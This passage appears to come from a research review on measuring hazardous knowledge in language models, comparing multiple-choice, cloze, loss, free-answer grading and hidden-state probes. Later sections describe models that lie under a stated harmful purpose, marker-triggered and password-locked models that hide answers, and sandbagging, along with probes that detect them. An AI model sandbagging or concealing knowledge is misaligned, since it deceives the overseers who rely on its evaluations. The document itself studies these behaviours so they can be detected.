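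### Less guessing, or a harder test?

Ordinary open models also score far lower on the cloze questions. O'Brien and colleagues report these accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Lettered, 1,273 questions | Cloze, 1,076 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Their unfiltered model | 52.79 | 36.34 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.04 | 36.15 |
| Gemma-3 4B Instruct | 63.86 | 38.10 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.32 | 42.94 |
| OLMo-2 7B Instruct | 66.38 | 45.35 |
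| Tulu-3 8B | 69.60 | 49.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.43 | 46.28 |

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell the furthest, by 26 points. The cloze set leaves out 197 of the 1,273 lettered questions, but that can explain at most a fifth of the fall. The model answered about 922 of the lettered questions correctly. Even if it got all 197 of the omitted questions right, it also got about 725 of the other 1,076 right, or 67.4 percent, which is 21 points above its cloze score.

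The order of the models also changes. Llama leads in the lettered format and Tulu-3 in the cloze format. Both were trained from the same base model, so the reversal probably has more to do with their later training than with what they learned in pretraining. Gemma-3 4B is 8 points ahead of the unfiltered model in the lettered format but level with it in the cloze format.

Harmless questions help to show how much of such a fall comes from the format. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, gave 22 models eight standard tests in both formats, with no worked examples in the prompt. These are the average accuracies, in percent:

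| Test | Subject | Lettered | Cloze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Easy | School science | 89.1 | 62.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 77.8 | 41.5 |
| MMLU | Exams in 57 subjects | 63.6 | 40.1 |
| OpenBookQA | Applying science facts | 73.5 | 43.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 69.4 | 39.7 |
| HellaSwag | What happens next in a scene | 34.4 | 70.8 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 60.3 | 78.0 |
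| WinoGrande | Which noun fills a gap | 58.1 | 65.6 |

On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 65.41 percent with lettered options and 41.88 percent without them. This fall of 23.5 points is nearly as large as the one on WMDP, so shortcuts peculiar to WMDP are unlikely to explain most of the fall there. The comparison is rough because Lee and colleagues did not end their cloze prompts with "Answer:" and kept questions that can't be answered without seeing the options. The fall on MMLU would probably be smaller with O'Brien and colleagues' procedure.

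A cloze test without worked examples can miss much of what a model knows. Adding one example to the prompt raised the same model's cloze score on CommonsenseQA from 47.58 to 66.95 percent, and ten examples raised it to 72.22 percent, close to the 75.92 percent it scored with letters and no examples. One question about everyday life does not teach a model the answers to hundreds of others, so the model must already have had most of that knowledge. *Global PIQA* also warns that base models can find the cloze format difficult without examples.

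On MMLU, ten examples helped much less. The cloze score rose to 49.70 percent, while the lettered score rose to 69.26. Some of the remaining gap may come from guessing, which the lettered format allows, and some may come from questions that make little sense without their options. These results do not show how much each contributes. For WMDP, the lettered score probably overstates what a model knows, and the cloze score probably understates it.

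The lettered format can also understate a model's ability. On HellaSwag, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B picked the right ending 78.48 percent of the time in the cloze format but only 25.19 percent in the lettered format, which is about chance. A chance-level score in one format is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge being tested, unless it has also failed in another format.

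A tester might try to choose the better format for each question. Lee and colleagues wrote rules for doing so, such as using the cloze format only if the answer completes the question's text naturally, and trained a small classifier to apply them. When the classifier chose the formats, all 22 models scored lower on MMLU than they had using their better single format throughout, by 7.9 points on average. This casts some doubt on using o3 to pick out questions that suit a cloze test, since o3 presumably relied on similar judgments about wording.

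Lee and colleagues' second classifier, which was trained on the models' own successes, seemed to work much better, but its inputs included the position of the right answer. On PIQA, which has two options per question, Llama 3.2 1B scored 49.08 percent with letters, about what it would get by always choosing the same letter. If it did, a classifier given the right answer's position could use the lettered format whenever that letter was correct and the cloze format otherwise. This alone would produce 88.1 percent, close to the reported 88.4, so the gain is poor evidence that the classifier chose the format that best reveals what the model knows.

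The best format also depends on model size. Qian and colleagues studied 26 models with two billion parameters each, trained on different texts in four languages, and three larger models with at least seven billion. They preferred test setups whose scores rose steadily during training, were clearly above chance, and ranked the models in a stable order. The cloze format was better by these criteria for the small models, while answer letters became increasingly competitive for the larger ones. Using several prompts per task and five worked examples helped at both sizes. However, these criteria favor steady scores, which a shortcut could also produce.

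In one comparison, two setups ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders. The models had the same architecture and differed only in their training text, much like models trained to compare deletion with rewriting. The setups differed in normalization and score averaging as well as format, so the format was not solely responsible. A developer who tries several setups before choosing one could get almost any ranking, which is a good reason to settle on a setup before looking at the scores.

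Qian and colleagues also describe a hybrid format, which lists the options without letters and scores the full text of each answer. Running all three formats on the same questions would help separate the effect of hiding the options from the effect of scoring words instead of letters.

### When an answer has several wordings

A model that has learned the right answer can still give the tester's wording a low probability. The probabilities of all possible continuations add up to 1, so each wording of the right answer takes some probability from the others. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, illustrate this with the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but if the listed option is "U.S. of A.", it gives "Canada" the higher probability because "Canada" is a much more common string. This matters less in the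 lettered format, since the model can match an unusual wording in the list to the answer it has learned.

Their correction uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much the question raises the probability of an answer:

PMI score(a) = log P(a | question) − log P(a | neutral lead-in)

The lead-in is a short phrase typical of the task, such as the words just before the answer. Holtzman and colleagues use one because a model's estimates for rare strings vary wildly when there is no context at all. Suppose "U.S. of A." has a log-probability of −9 after the question and −14 after the lead-in, while "Canada" has −4 and −6. "Canada" is more probable after the question, but the question raises the log-probability of "U.S. of A." by 5 and that of "Canada" by only 2, so PMI picks "U.S. of A.", which is the right answer.

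Two earlier corrections are similar. GPT-3's developers divided the answer's probability after the question by its probability after the bare string "A:", but reported this for only three datasets. Contextual calibration rescales the probabilities so that all answers are equally likely when the input has no content.

No single score is best on every test. These are results for the largest GPT-3 model, in percent:

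| Test | Lead-in only, no question | Sum | Average per token | PMI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Easy | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |

Researchers still vary the correction by test. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), for example, applies PMI to OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA but normalizes by character count for ARC-Easy and HellaSwag. On OpenBookQA, the choice of score changed the accuracy of GPT-3, an old model, by 25 points, so a cloze result means little unless the report states which normalization it used.

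A model can still use some shortcuts when the options are hidden, as the first column of the table shows. GPT-3 scored 43.5 percent on HellaSwag without seeing the question, compared with 25 percent for guessing, because the right endings were more probable as text. Running the same check on WMDP's cloze questions would require scoring each answer a second time, after a neutral lead-in.

Competition between wordings also makes the cloze format sensitive to how the training text framed a fact. Suppose one model learned what road crews spread on ice from news reports, and another learned it from a chemistry textbook. If the listed answer is "sodium chloride", the first model may score badly because it gives most of its probability to "salt". PMI should correct part of this, since the first model probably also gives "sodium chloride" a lower probability than the second does after the neutral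 lead-in.

This may be why the gap between Janeiro and colleagues' matched English and Spanish models disappeared when the models wrote out their answers. O'Brien and colleagues used length normalization, which does not address the problem. The research-paper wording of many WMDP questions could therefore bias the study's cloze scores more than its scores with lettered options.

### The likelihood of whole documents

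A tester can also do without questions and measure how well a model predicts existing text on a subject. The usual measure is the loss, which is the average log-probability per token with the sign reversed. For a document of T tokens:

loss = −[log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + … + log P(token T | all earlier tokens)] / T

A lower loss means better prediction. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford used loss alongside three kinds of question. They removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, tried to preserve neighboring subjects such as biology, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. One filter deleted whole documents, and two others worked on single tokens. Loss masking leaves medical tokens in the text but does not train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces those tokens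 with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

Rathi and Radford expressed the effect in terms of training compute. They plotted loss against compute for unfiltered models and read off how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match a filtered model's loss on medical articles. To match the largest model trained with token removal, an unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 as much compute, which they call a 7,000-fold compute slowdown. For document filtering, the slowdown was about 30-fold.

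The 7,000 figure seems to be partly extrapolated. Compute in this kind of training grows roughly with the square of model size, so their smallest model used about 1/900 as much compute as their largest, and the matching unfiltered model would have to be smaller still. The figure also describes prediction of medical text in general, so it doesn't mean the model retained 1/7,000 of the facts.

Rathi and Radford do not rely on loss alone, because loss masking directly stops training from improving the model's predictions of medical tokens, which is what loss measures. A high loss on those tokens therefore mostly reflects what the filter did. They consider multiple-choice and free-answer questions a fairer test of whether the model has lost the ability.

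Loss has another drawback when models have learned from differently framed text, because it averages over every token and most tokens do not state facts. Suppose 20 tokens of a 1,000-token article state the facts. Knowing the facts might raise the log-probability of each of those tokens by 5, which lowers the loss by 0.1. Knowing the style of such articles might raise the log-probability of each of the other 980 tokens by 0.1, which lowers the loss by about the same amount. A model that learned the facts from conversations full of warnings could therefore have about the same loss on the article as a model that knew the style but none of the facts.

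Rathi and Radford reduced this problem by stripping unrelated tokens from their medical test articles. They also measured loss on biology articles, and the token-filtered models had low biology loss for a given medical loss, so unfamiliarity with scientific prose probably does not explain their result. But both sets of texts were research articles, so the comparison does not show what would happen if the training text had framed the same facts differently.

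A model can have a high loss and still have the knowledge. RMU, the unlearning method that Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP, scrambles a model's hidden states on the unwanted subject. After RMU, Rathi and Radford's model had a loss of 10.73 on medical text, about three times that of the model with token removal. A model that spread probability evenly over a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens would have a loss of 11.5, so the RMU model must have been bad at predicting even ordinary words in medical text. Its loss dropped steeply within a couple of steps of further training on medical text, too few to teach it medicine from scratch.

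Only the 1.8-billion-parameter models were capable enough for the questions. After training on about 122,000 multiple-choice examples, the filtered models scored around chance on questions from Indian and American medical exams, and they lost little or nothing on other subjects. A cloze test on the base models gave the same pattern. In contrast, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models reached chance only in the cloze format.

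To test free-form answers, Rathi and Radford trained the models to chat, gave them common health questions, and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the replies. Token filtering made the replies three to four times less relevant and coherent. Correctness fell tenfold according to the paper's text, and up to twentyfold according to a figure caption. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with token removal explained that a cold is a lack of heat, usually below 10°C. Document filtering had a smaller effect, and none of the filters did much harm to answers on general topics.

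## Asking for free answers and separating refusals from errors

A free-answer test gives a model only the question and grades what it writes. The model has to produce the fact instead of recognizing it, which is closer to what a person seeking a hazardous fact would need from it. But a tendency to refuse distorts free answers far more than it distorts a comparison of probabilities. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee and colleagues at NAVER AI Lab asked several models WMDP's biology questions without the answer options. A model they had trained to refuse got 5.3 percent right, and an unlearned model got 8.4 percent. The scores are similar, but the refusing model declined 87.9 percent of the questions and the unlearned model only 0.4 percent.

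### Producing an answer instead of picking one

Multiple-choice questions mainly test whether a model can rank the options or confirm one of them, according to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025). Someone who cannot name the capital of Kazakhstan might still pick Astana from a list of four cities if they know the other three are capitals of other countries.

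*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) illustrates the difference with harmless questions about one day's news. Chatbots got 86.9 percent right with answer options and between 70.2 and 71.1 percent without them, depending on the grader. The chatbots could look things up, so the gap does not measure memory alone.

The gap was larger for Qwen2.5-14B, the instruction-trained model at the center of Lee and colleagues' experiments. It scored 79.2 percent on WMDP's biology questions with lettered options and 42.7 percent without them. Lucky guesses explain only a small part of this. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, then:

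accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 4

An accuracy of 79.2 percent gives a k of 72.3 percent, so guessing accounts for about 7 points of the 36.5-point drop. On the virology questions from MMLU, the same model fell from 53.6 to 34.3 percent. The formula predicts a fall to 38.1 percent, so guessing accounts for most of the drop there.

The free-answer set may also include the 197 questions that O'Brien and colleagues dropped because they make no sense without their options. These could account for at most another 15.5 points. The remaining 14 or so points probably come from shortcuts, partial knowledge that helps eliminate options, and strict grading.

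### Deciding what counts as an answer

Testers now usually have another language model grade free answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* reports that recent models can do this cheaply and well when given the reference answer. Such a grader can accept "table salt" when the reference is "sodium chloride". Accepting different wordings reduces the competition between them that distorts cloze scores, and it should make the result depend less on how the training text framed the fact.

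A grader that only marks answers right or wrong counts every refusal as an error, so a low score can reflect either missing knowledge or refusals. The usual remedy is to add a third label for questions the model doesn't answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the SimpleQA test, sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted.

The label "not attempted" covers more than refusals. If the reference is 120,000, the SimpleQA grader marks "100,000" as incorrect but "around 100,000" as not attempted. *Cortex* (2026) uses the same three labels and groups refusals, admissions of ignorance and overly vague answers under "not attempted". The study of news chatbots counted hedged replies such as "I could not find" as incorrect. Two tests can therefore report different error rates for identical answers.

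Different kinds of failed answer give different evidence about what a model learned. Suppose the question is how tall the Eiffel Tower is, and the reference answer is 330 metres. "I can't discuss that" gives almost no evidence of what the model knows. "I don't know" is some evidence that the figure is missing. "More than 300 metres" suggests that the model knows the rough height but not the exact figure, as one might expect if a rewritten training text kept the subject and dropped the particulars. A tester comparing deletion with rewriting would want to count these replies separately.

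### A model that knows the answer and refuses

Lee and colleagues call their method Token Inoculation. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5-14B on 15,000 documents, a third of them from WMDP's collection of biology papers, with a special marker before the more hazardous sentences. They then fine-tuned the model to give hazardous answers after the marker and to refuse the same questions without it. The provider keeps the marker out of ordinary use, so users should get refusals.

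They compared this model with the original and three others. One received the same refusal examples but no marked answers. The other two went through unlearning, one by RMU and the other by a method called NPO. Each model could write up to 256 tokens per question. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained any of 16 typical phrases, such as an apology. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared the remaining replies with the reference answer.

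These are the results on WMDP's biology questions, in percent. The last column divides the correct answers by all correct or incorrect ones, the same ratio that Calderon and colleagues used to grade a question:

| Model | Correct | Refused | Incorrect | Correct among answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 42.7 | 0.5 | 56.7 | 43.0 |
| Token Inoculation | 5.3 | 87.9 | 6.8 | 43.8 |
| Refusal training only | 2.0 | 94.7 | 3.4 | 37.0 |
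| RMU | 8.4 | 0.4 | 91.2 | 8.4 |
| NPO | 2.5 | 0.0 | 97.5 | 2.5 |

The inoculated model refused so many questions that its accuracy reveals little about how much it knows. Its score without refusals could be anywhere from 5.3 percent, if it knew none of the answers it withheld, to 93.2 percent, if it knew them all. The same range for the RMU model is only 8.4 to 8.8 percent. The inoculated model may therefore know far more than the RMU model, even though its accuracy is slightly lower.

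When the inoculated model answered, it was right about as often as the original. This suggests that it kept its knowledge, but the evidence is weak. It answered only about 154 questions, which gives a standard error of 4 points, and those questions were not a random sample. If it refused the hardest questions, its accuracy on the rest would be higher than its accuracy on the full set.

Supplying the marker is a more direct check. After a further round of refusal training, the inoculated model answered 1.3 percent of the questions correctly without the marker and 43.6 percent with it. Some of those correct answers could reflect new knowledge, since the training included 5,000 of WMDP's biology papers and questions based on that collection. But the score with the marker is so close to the original model's 42.7 percent that the model must have kept most of what it knew.

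After the same extra round, the model given only refusal training scored 0.6 percent without the marker and 0.5 percent with it. Its training had never connected the marker with answers, so the test had no way to get past its refusals, and the low scores are not evidence that it had lost the knowledge.

Errors are better evidence of missing knowledge than refusals are, but they don't prove it. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, a little further training undid much of RMU's effect. The NPO model seems more broadly damaged. It got only 5.4 percent of the MMLU virology questions right, against 34.3 percent for the original, so its errors on WMDP are weak evidence about its hazardous knowledge in particular.

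A refusal also does not show that the model is withholding something hazardous. The original model refused none of the virology questions, while the inoculated model refused 30.1 percent and the model given only refusal training refused 48.2 percent.

Because the scoring applies the phrase list before it checks for correctness, a reply that opens with an apology and then gives the right answer counts as a refusal. This matters for models trained on rewritten text. If such a model learned from that text to open with a disclaimer, it might state many facts and still appear to withhold them, or it might use up its 256 tokens before reaching the fact.

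Developers also test versions of their models without the usual safeguards. Anthropic did this for parts of its September 2026 system card on Claude Mythos 5.1, but even that version occasionally refused.

### Wrong answers that still contain hazardous detail

Unlike a wrong letter on a multiple-choice test, a wrong free answer might still contain hazardous information. Lee and colleagues therefore had three language models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B) judge every response, including the refusals. The judges looked for specifics, such as quantities or procedures, that could help someone produce a biological hazard or make one worse. A response counted as hazardous if at least one judge flagged it.

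By this rule, 45.0 percent of the original model's responses were hazardous, compared with 13.8 percent for RMU, 16.9 percent for NPO and 6.9 percent for Token Inoculation. These are shares of all responses, so they include correct answers. At least 5 percent of the RMU model's responses must have been both wrong and hazardous, even if the judges flagged all its correct answers and refusals as hazardous.

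The effect is clearer on 142 questions whose correct answers at least two judges considered hazardous. The judges flagged 38.7 percent of the RMU model's responses to these questions, although it got only 9.9 percent right and refused 1.4 percent. At least 27 percent of its responses were therefore wrong but still contained details that a judge considered hazardous. The judges flagged 8.5 percent of the inoculated model's responses to the same questions.

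The inoculated model's figures are low because it refused so often. It answered only 12.1 percent of all the questions. If the judges flagged none of its refusals, they flagged 57 percent of its answers, compared with 14 percent for RMU. A user who got past the refusals would probably find its answers about as detailed as the original model's.

The reliability of these numbers depends on the judges, who often disagreed. The judges also rated the correct option of each WMDP question as if a model had given it as an answer. At least one judge flagged 297 of these options as hazardous, at least two flagged 142, and all three flagged 77. More than half of the 297 were therefore flagged by only one judge. Requiring two judges to agree would probably have lowered all the percentages for the models' responses.

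The ranking of the methods is more robust. Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 297 questions and on the 77. The inoculated model's share was 13.8 percent on the larger set and 5.2 percent on the smaller, while the shares for RMU and NPO were at least 33.7 percent on both.

The judges did not see the reference answers, so they could not check whether a detail was right. An invented quantity might be useless to an attacker but can still look as hazardous as a real one. Length probably also affects what the judges flag. At least one judge flagged 23 percent of the correct options but 45 percent of the original model's responses, perhaps because a written reply has room for much more detail than an answer option. Lee and colleagues report no comparison with human experts, and they ran each model only once in this format.

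The hazard share is a poor measure of knowledge because a model can write fluently and specifically about a subject while getting most of the facts wrong. On the 142 questions, the judges flagged 88.7 percent of the original model's responses, but the model answered only 25.4 percent of the questions correctly. Someone assessing the danger to the public would want both numbers, but only the share of correct answers is direct evidence of whether the model learned the facts.

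### The same question with a harmful purpose attached

A model can also withhold a fact by giving a wrong answer instead of refusing. A tester can look for this by asking the same question with and without a reason to withhold the answer. For example, a model might normally say that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but say "Perth" whenever the user admits to cheating in a pub quiz. A tester who asked only after such an admission would wrongly conclude that the model did not know the capital.

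*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) applies this comparison to hazardous subjects. Its main aim is to train a model to report accurately on its own behavior, and it needed examples of answers that the model did not believe. The researchers took multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry from WMDP and two other sets, and put them to Qwen3.6-27B:

1. They asked each question in three neutral wordings, five times per wording. They kept it only if the model chose the same letter at least four times out of five with every wording. This letter is the model's normal answer.
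2. They asked again, five times, with an added sentence in which the user states a harmful purpose. Another model had already removed combinations in which the question had no plausible connection to the purpose.
3. They labeled the case a lie if at least four of the five answers differed from the normal one, and honest if at least four matched it. They left out refusals and unclear cases.

This produced 73 changed answers and 3,983 unchanged ones. The researchers kept all 73 and matched them with 73 unchanged cases, for a test set of 146 items. By design, half of the test items are lies, compared with 1.8 percent of the full pool. The researchers found from the model's reasoning that it often recognized that it should refuse but answered truthfully anyway.

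Chance is unlikely to explain most of the 73 cases. If a model gives its normal answer 90 percent of the time, at least four of five samples will differ from that answer on about one question in 2,200, or about 2 cases in a pool of this size. At 80 percent, chance would produce about 27 cases. But the added sentence may have changed some answers by confusing the model or altering how it read the question. Calling all 73 cases lies assumes that the model changed its answer each time because of the stated purpose.

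Each label compares the model's answer with its own normal answer, whether or not that matches the answer key, because the aim is to detect departures from what the model believes. A model that sincerely believes Sydney is the capital of Australia will say so with or without the pub quiz. Scoring against the key would mark its answer to the cheating user wrong and could mistake it for withholding, even though the model answered as it normally does. Scoring against the key would also miss the departure when a model that normally says "Sydney" switches to "Canberra" for the cheating user, because the new answer is correct.

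WMDP's answer key may also contain many errors. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, had a model without refusal training check the questions. The model judged that 20 percent had the wrong answer marked as correct, 8 percent were ambiguous or had several correct answers, and 2 percent had no correct answer. After checking some by hand, Cooney and colleagues suggest that roughly a third of the set may be mislabeled.

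That estimate is hard to reconcile with the leading models' scores. If the answer key were wrong on 22 percent of the questions, a model that always chose the correct answer where there was one would score about 78 percent, yet several models score about 90 percent on the biology part. Either the estimate is too high, or these models have learned to reproduce the key's mistakes, for example from cues in the options or from copies of the test in their training data.

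Even a lower error rate can distort a search for lies. Cooney and colleagues also examined Liars' Bench, an earlier dataset that used WMDP's key to pick out lies told under a harmful purpose. Their checking model disagreed with the key on 34 percent of the answers labeled as lies and 13 percent of those labeled honest, so some of the supposed lies may have been correct answers. A wrong key also affects the grading of free answers, because a grader that uses it as a reference will mark a right answer as incorrect.

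The 1.8 percent figure is mildly reassuring for measuring knowledge. A stated harmful purpose seldom made this model switch to a wrong letter, so mentions of harm in a test question would not have hidden much of its knowledge this way. But the figure excludes refusals, which are the more obvious response to a harmful purpose. It also comes from one model answering without step-by-step reasoning, and only from questions on which that model already had a stable answer.

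### Base models that never get to the answer

A base model has not been trained to refuse, so a low score on free answers usually has another cause. Given a question about the capital of Australia, it might write more quiz questions, or a forum reply complaining that people should look things up themselves. The grading prompt in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) groups replies that do not address the question with refusals and admissions of ignorance. For a base model, counting these off-topic replies separately is useful because they suggest a problem with the prompt and provide little evidence about the model's knowledge or willingness to answer.

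A base model may also answer the question and then keep writing. If it gives "Canberra" as Australia's capital, then adds a new question about Canada's capital and answers "Toronto", a grader that reads the whole text may penalize the second answer. Testers can avoid this by grading only the part that answers the original question. In *Cortex*, for instance, an earlier step extracts the answer from the response and passes it to the grader.

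Worked examples in the prompt make a base model more likely to answer at all. The tester can also train the model to chat first, as Rathi and Radford did before they asked their filtered models about health. Chat training makes the answers easier to grade, but it changes the model being measured, and the chat data may teach it some of the facts. A fair comparison would at least give every model the same chat training.

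Suppose a base model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly and 40 incorrectly, and writes something irrelevant for the other 30. Its accuracy is 30 percent, but it was right on 43 percent of the questions it answered. If better examples in the prompt reduce the irrelevant replies to 5 and raise the correct ones to 40, the original score was too low because of the format, since the model has learned nothing new about the subject.

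The share of irrelevant replies can also depend on how the training text framed its facts. A model trained on many rewritten documents may respond to a sensitive question by explaining why the subject is sensitive. It may also refuse, since some of Maini and colleagues' rewritten texts contain refusals. If a tester counts these replies as errors, the model could score lower than one trained on the original documents, even if both hold the same facts. Lee and colleagues' free-answer results cannot show how large this effect is, because all their models had instruction training.

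Sampling several answers to each question recovers some, but not all, of the facts that a single attempt misses. A model can fail to produce an answer in 1,000 samples even when that answer can be identified as correct from the model's internal activations.

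## Reading knowledge from a model's internal activations

A linear probe can score candidate answers from a model's hidden states, so it can identify some correct answers that the model never writes. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) found such answers for 9 percent of its questions, and *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) read answers from models instructed or trained to hide them. Both studies tested only instruction-tuned models. A probe can also be accurate for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge, so its results mean little without controls. Probing requires access to hidden states, which outsiders usually have only for models with public weights.

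### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Gekhman and colleagues start with a question, a set of right answers (one answer in several wordings) and a set of plausible wrong ones. Some scoring method gives each answer a number. The model's knowledge, K, is the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score:

K(question) = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

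The value for the fact is the average over all m wordings of the question:

K(fact) = [K(wording 1) + K(wording 2) + … + K(wording m)] / m

A model's K can vary widely with the scoring method. Output-based scores use only the model's output probabilities. They include the probability of the answer, that probability normalized for length, and P(True), which measures how strongly the model favors calling an answer correct when it is shown that answer alone. Internal scores can also use hidden states. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher average K than every output-based score, by more than chance variation would explain.

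In one example, Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability | P(True) | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
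| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The answer's probability ranks three of them correctly, P(True) five, and the probe all eight, so K is 0.375, 0.625 and 1, respectively. K depends only on the order of the scores. The probe gives even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50 percent chance of being right, so it would have rejected every candidate if used as a true-or-false test.

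### Answers that rank first but never appear

The full study tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions were about who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. Gekhman and colleagues chose these questions because the answers are hard to guess and usually have one clear form. For each question, they collected the model's default answer and 1,000 random samples, and added the listed correct answer if the model had not produced it.

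A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, graded the candidate answers. It agreed with human graders more than 99 percent of the time, but high agreement was easy to reach because wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1. Of the answers it marked as right, 91 to 100 percent were right, depending on the type of question, and this is the more useful figure.

The probe was trained on 2,000 other questions, nearly all of which the model could answer. The training data included one right and one wrong answer from the model for each question. If the wrong answers had come mainly from questions the model could not answer, the probe might have learned to detect unfamiliar questions, which would not help it rank answers to the same question.

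In all 12 combinations of model and question type, the probe gave a higher K than any of the three output-based scores. The average relative gap was 40 percent, which is, for example, the difference between ranking 50 and 70 percent of pairs correctly. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama, which implies roughly 49 percent for Mistral. P(True) was always the best output-based score. A tester without access to hidden states can therefore detect some of the knowledge missing from a model's written answers by asking the model to check candidate answers.

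On 56 percent of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right. On 9 percent of all questions, the probe ranked the listed answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2 percent when counting only cases where no version of the right answer appeared in the samples and the listed answer had a probability below 1 percent. Those cases make up about one in eight of the questions on which sampling failed.

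Luck explains few of these cases. The grading counts imply that each marriage question had about 220 distinct candidates, so a random ranking would rarely put the right one first. The training method also makes it less likely that the probe simply learned to favor probable answers. Its training examples of right answers were the model's default answers, so a probe that had learned this would have ranked these improbable answers low.

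The probe still missed many answers. It ranked a correct answer first on 32.0 percent of the questions, with the listed answer always among the candidates. By default, the models answered 21.2 percent correctly. The models may not know the other answers, or the probe may fail to detect them.

The definition averages over wordings, but the study used only one wording per question to limit computation. Calderon and colleagues found that models often recall a fact in response to one question and not another, so some of the hidden answers might appear if the tester rephrased the question. The study also compared the probe with only three output-based scores, while the definition requires the probe to beat every such score. Unlike PMI, none of the three corrects for how common an answer is in general, and a better output-based score might narrow the gap.

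### Recognizing the right option among decoys

Dingeto adapted a method from criminal investigation, the Concealed Information Test. An investigator shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and measures whether the suspect responds more strongly to the true one. The version for language models, Probe of Internal Recognition (PIR), works as follows:

1. The tester shows the model a question with its options and records the hidden state at the last token of each option.
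2. For questions the model is known to answer correctly, the tester subtracts the average hidden state of the wrong options from that of the right option. The average of these differences is the "recognition direction".
3. For a new question, the tester projects each option's hidden state onto this direction and takes the option with the highest score as the one the model recognizes.
4. The tester does the same for questions the model does not know, to see how often the method finds the right option anyway.

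If h is an option's hidden state and w is the recognition direction, then:

w = average over known questions of [h(right option) − average h(wrong options)]

score(option) = h(option) · w

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but suppose they had only two and w were (2, −1). If the hidden states for Sydney, Perth, Canberra and Hobart were (1, 2), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 1), the scores would be 0, −1, 3 and 1. Canberra has the highest score, so under PIR the model would count as recognizing it as Australia's capital, even if the model had answered "Sydney".

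Dingeto calls the method "reference-free" because it needs neither a separate honest model nor a collection of true and false statements, but step 2 does need an answer key. Ten questions with known answers were enough to find the hidden answer 82 percent of the time on Gemma-2-9B, and using up to 160 made little difference.

In the main experiment, eight models from five families (Gemma, Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi) were told to give answers that contradicted what they knew. PIR found the right option on 70 to 87 percent of the known questions and 28 to 40 percent of the unknown ones, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Partial knowledge and clues in the options could explain why PIR did better than chance on the unknown questions.

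A tester can use this contrast over a set of questions to estimate whether a model knows a subject, but it is too weak on a single question to establish that the model knows a particular fact. If PIR finds the right option on 85 percent of known questions and 30 percent of unknown ones, a correct reading on one question multiplies the odds that the model knows the answer by a little less than three.

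The result also depends on technical choices, such as which layer and token the probe reads. On Gemma-2-9B, recognition peaked at 85 percent in the middle layers and was close to the unknown-question level in the earliest and latest ones. Reading the first token of each option instead of the last reduced it to 53 percent. In Gemma-3, a few numbers in the hidden states are so large that they dominate the score, and recognition was 38.9 percent before rescaling and 73.5 percent after. A tester who skipped rescaling could have mistaken a measurement failure for missing knowledge. Running the probe on questions the model openly answers correctly would reveal the problem.

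### Sandbagging

A model that sandbags does worse on a test than it could. If it does this by avoiding right answers, its score will be detectably below chance. Guessing on 868 four-option questions would produce a score of about 25 percent, with a standard error of 1.5 points, so a score of 20 percent would be strong evidence that the model recognizes the right answers and avoids them. A model that imitates a weaker one is harder to detect because its score looks ordinary.

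Dingeto trained versions of Gemma-2-9B to sandbag and also tested a "password-locked" version by other researchers, which shows its full ability only when the prompt contains a password. These are the recognition rates, in percent:

| How the model hides its answers | Known questions it answers wrongly | Unknown questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions to deceive (eight models) | 70–87 | 28–40 |
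| Training to answer wrongly unless a trigger appears | 85 | 30 |
| Training to imitate a weaker model | 63 | 34 |
| Password lock | 93 | about 30 |

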